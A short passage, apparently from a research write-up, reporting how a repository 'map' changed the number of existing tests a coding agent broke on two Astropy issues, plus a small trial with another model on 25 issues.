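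Two Astropy issues account for 390 of the 407 fewer broken tests. Under the default prompt, the agent broke all 322 existing tests on one and all 80 on the other. With the map, it broke 12 on the first and submitted no patch for the second. Alonso and colleagues also tried the map with another model on 25 issues, where the number resolved rose from 6 to 8, too small a change to rule out chance.
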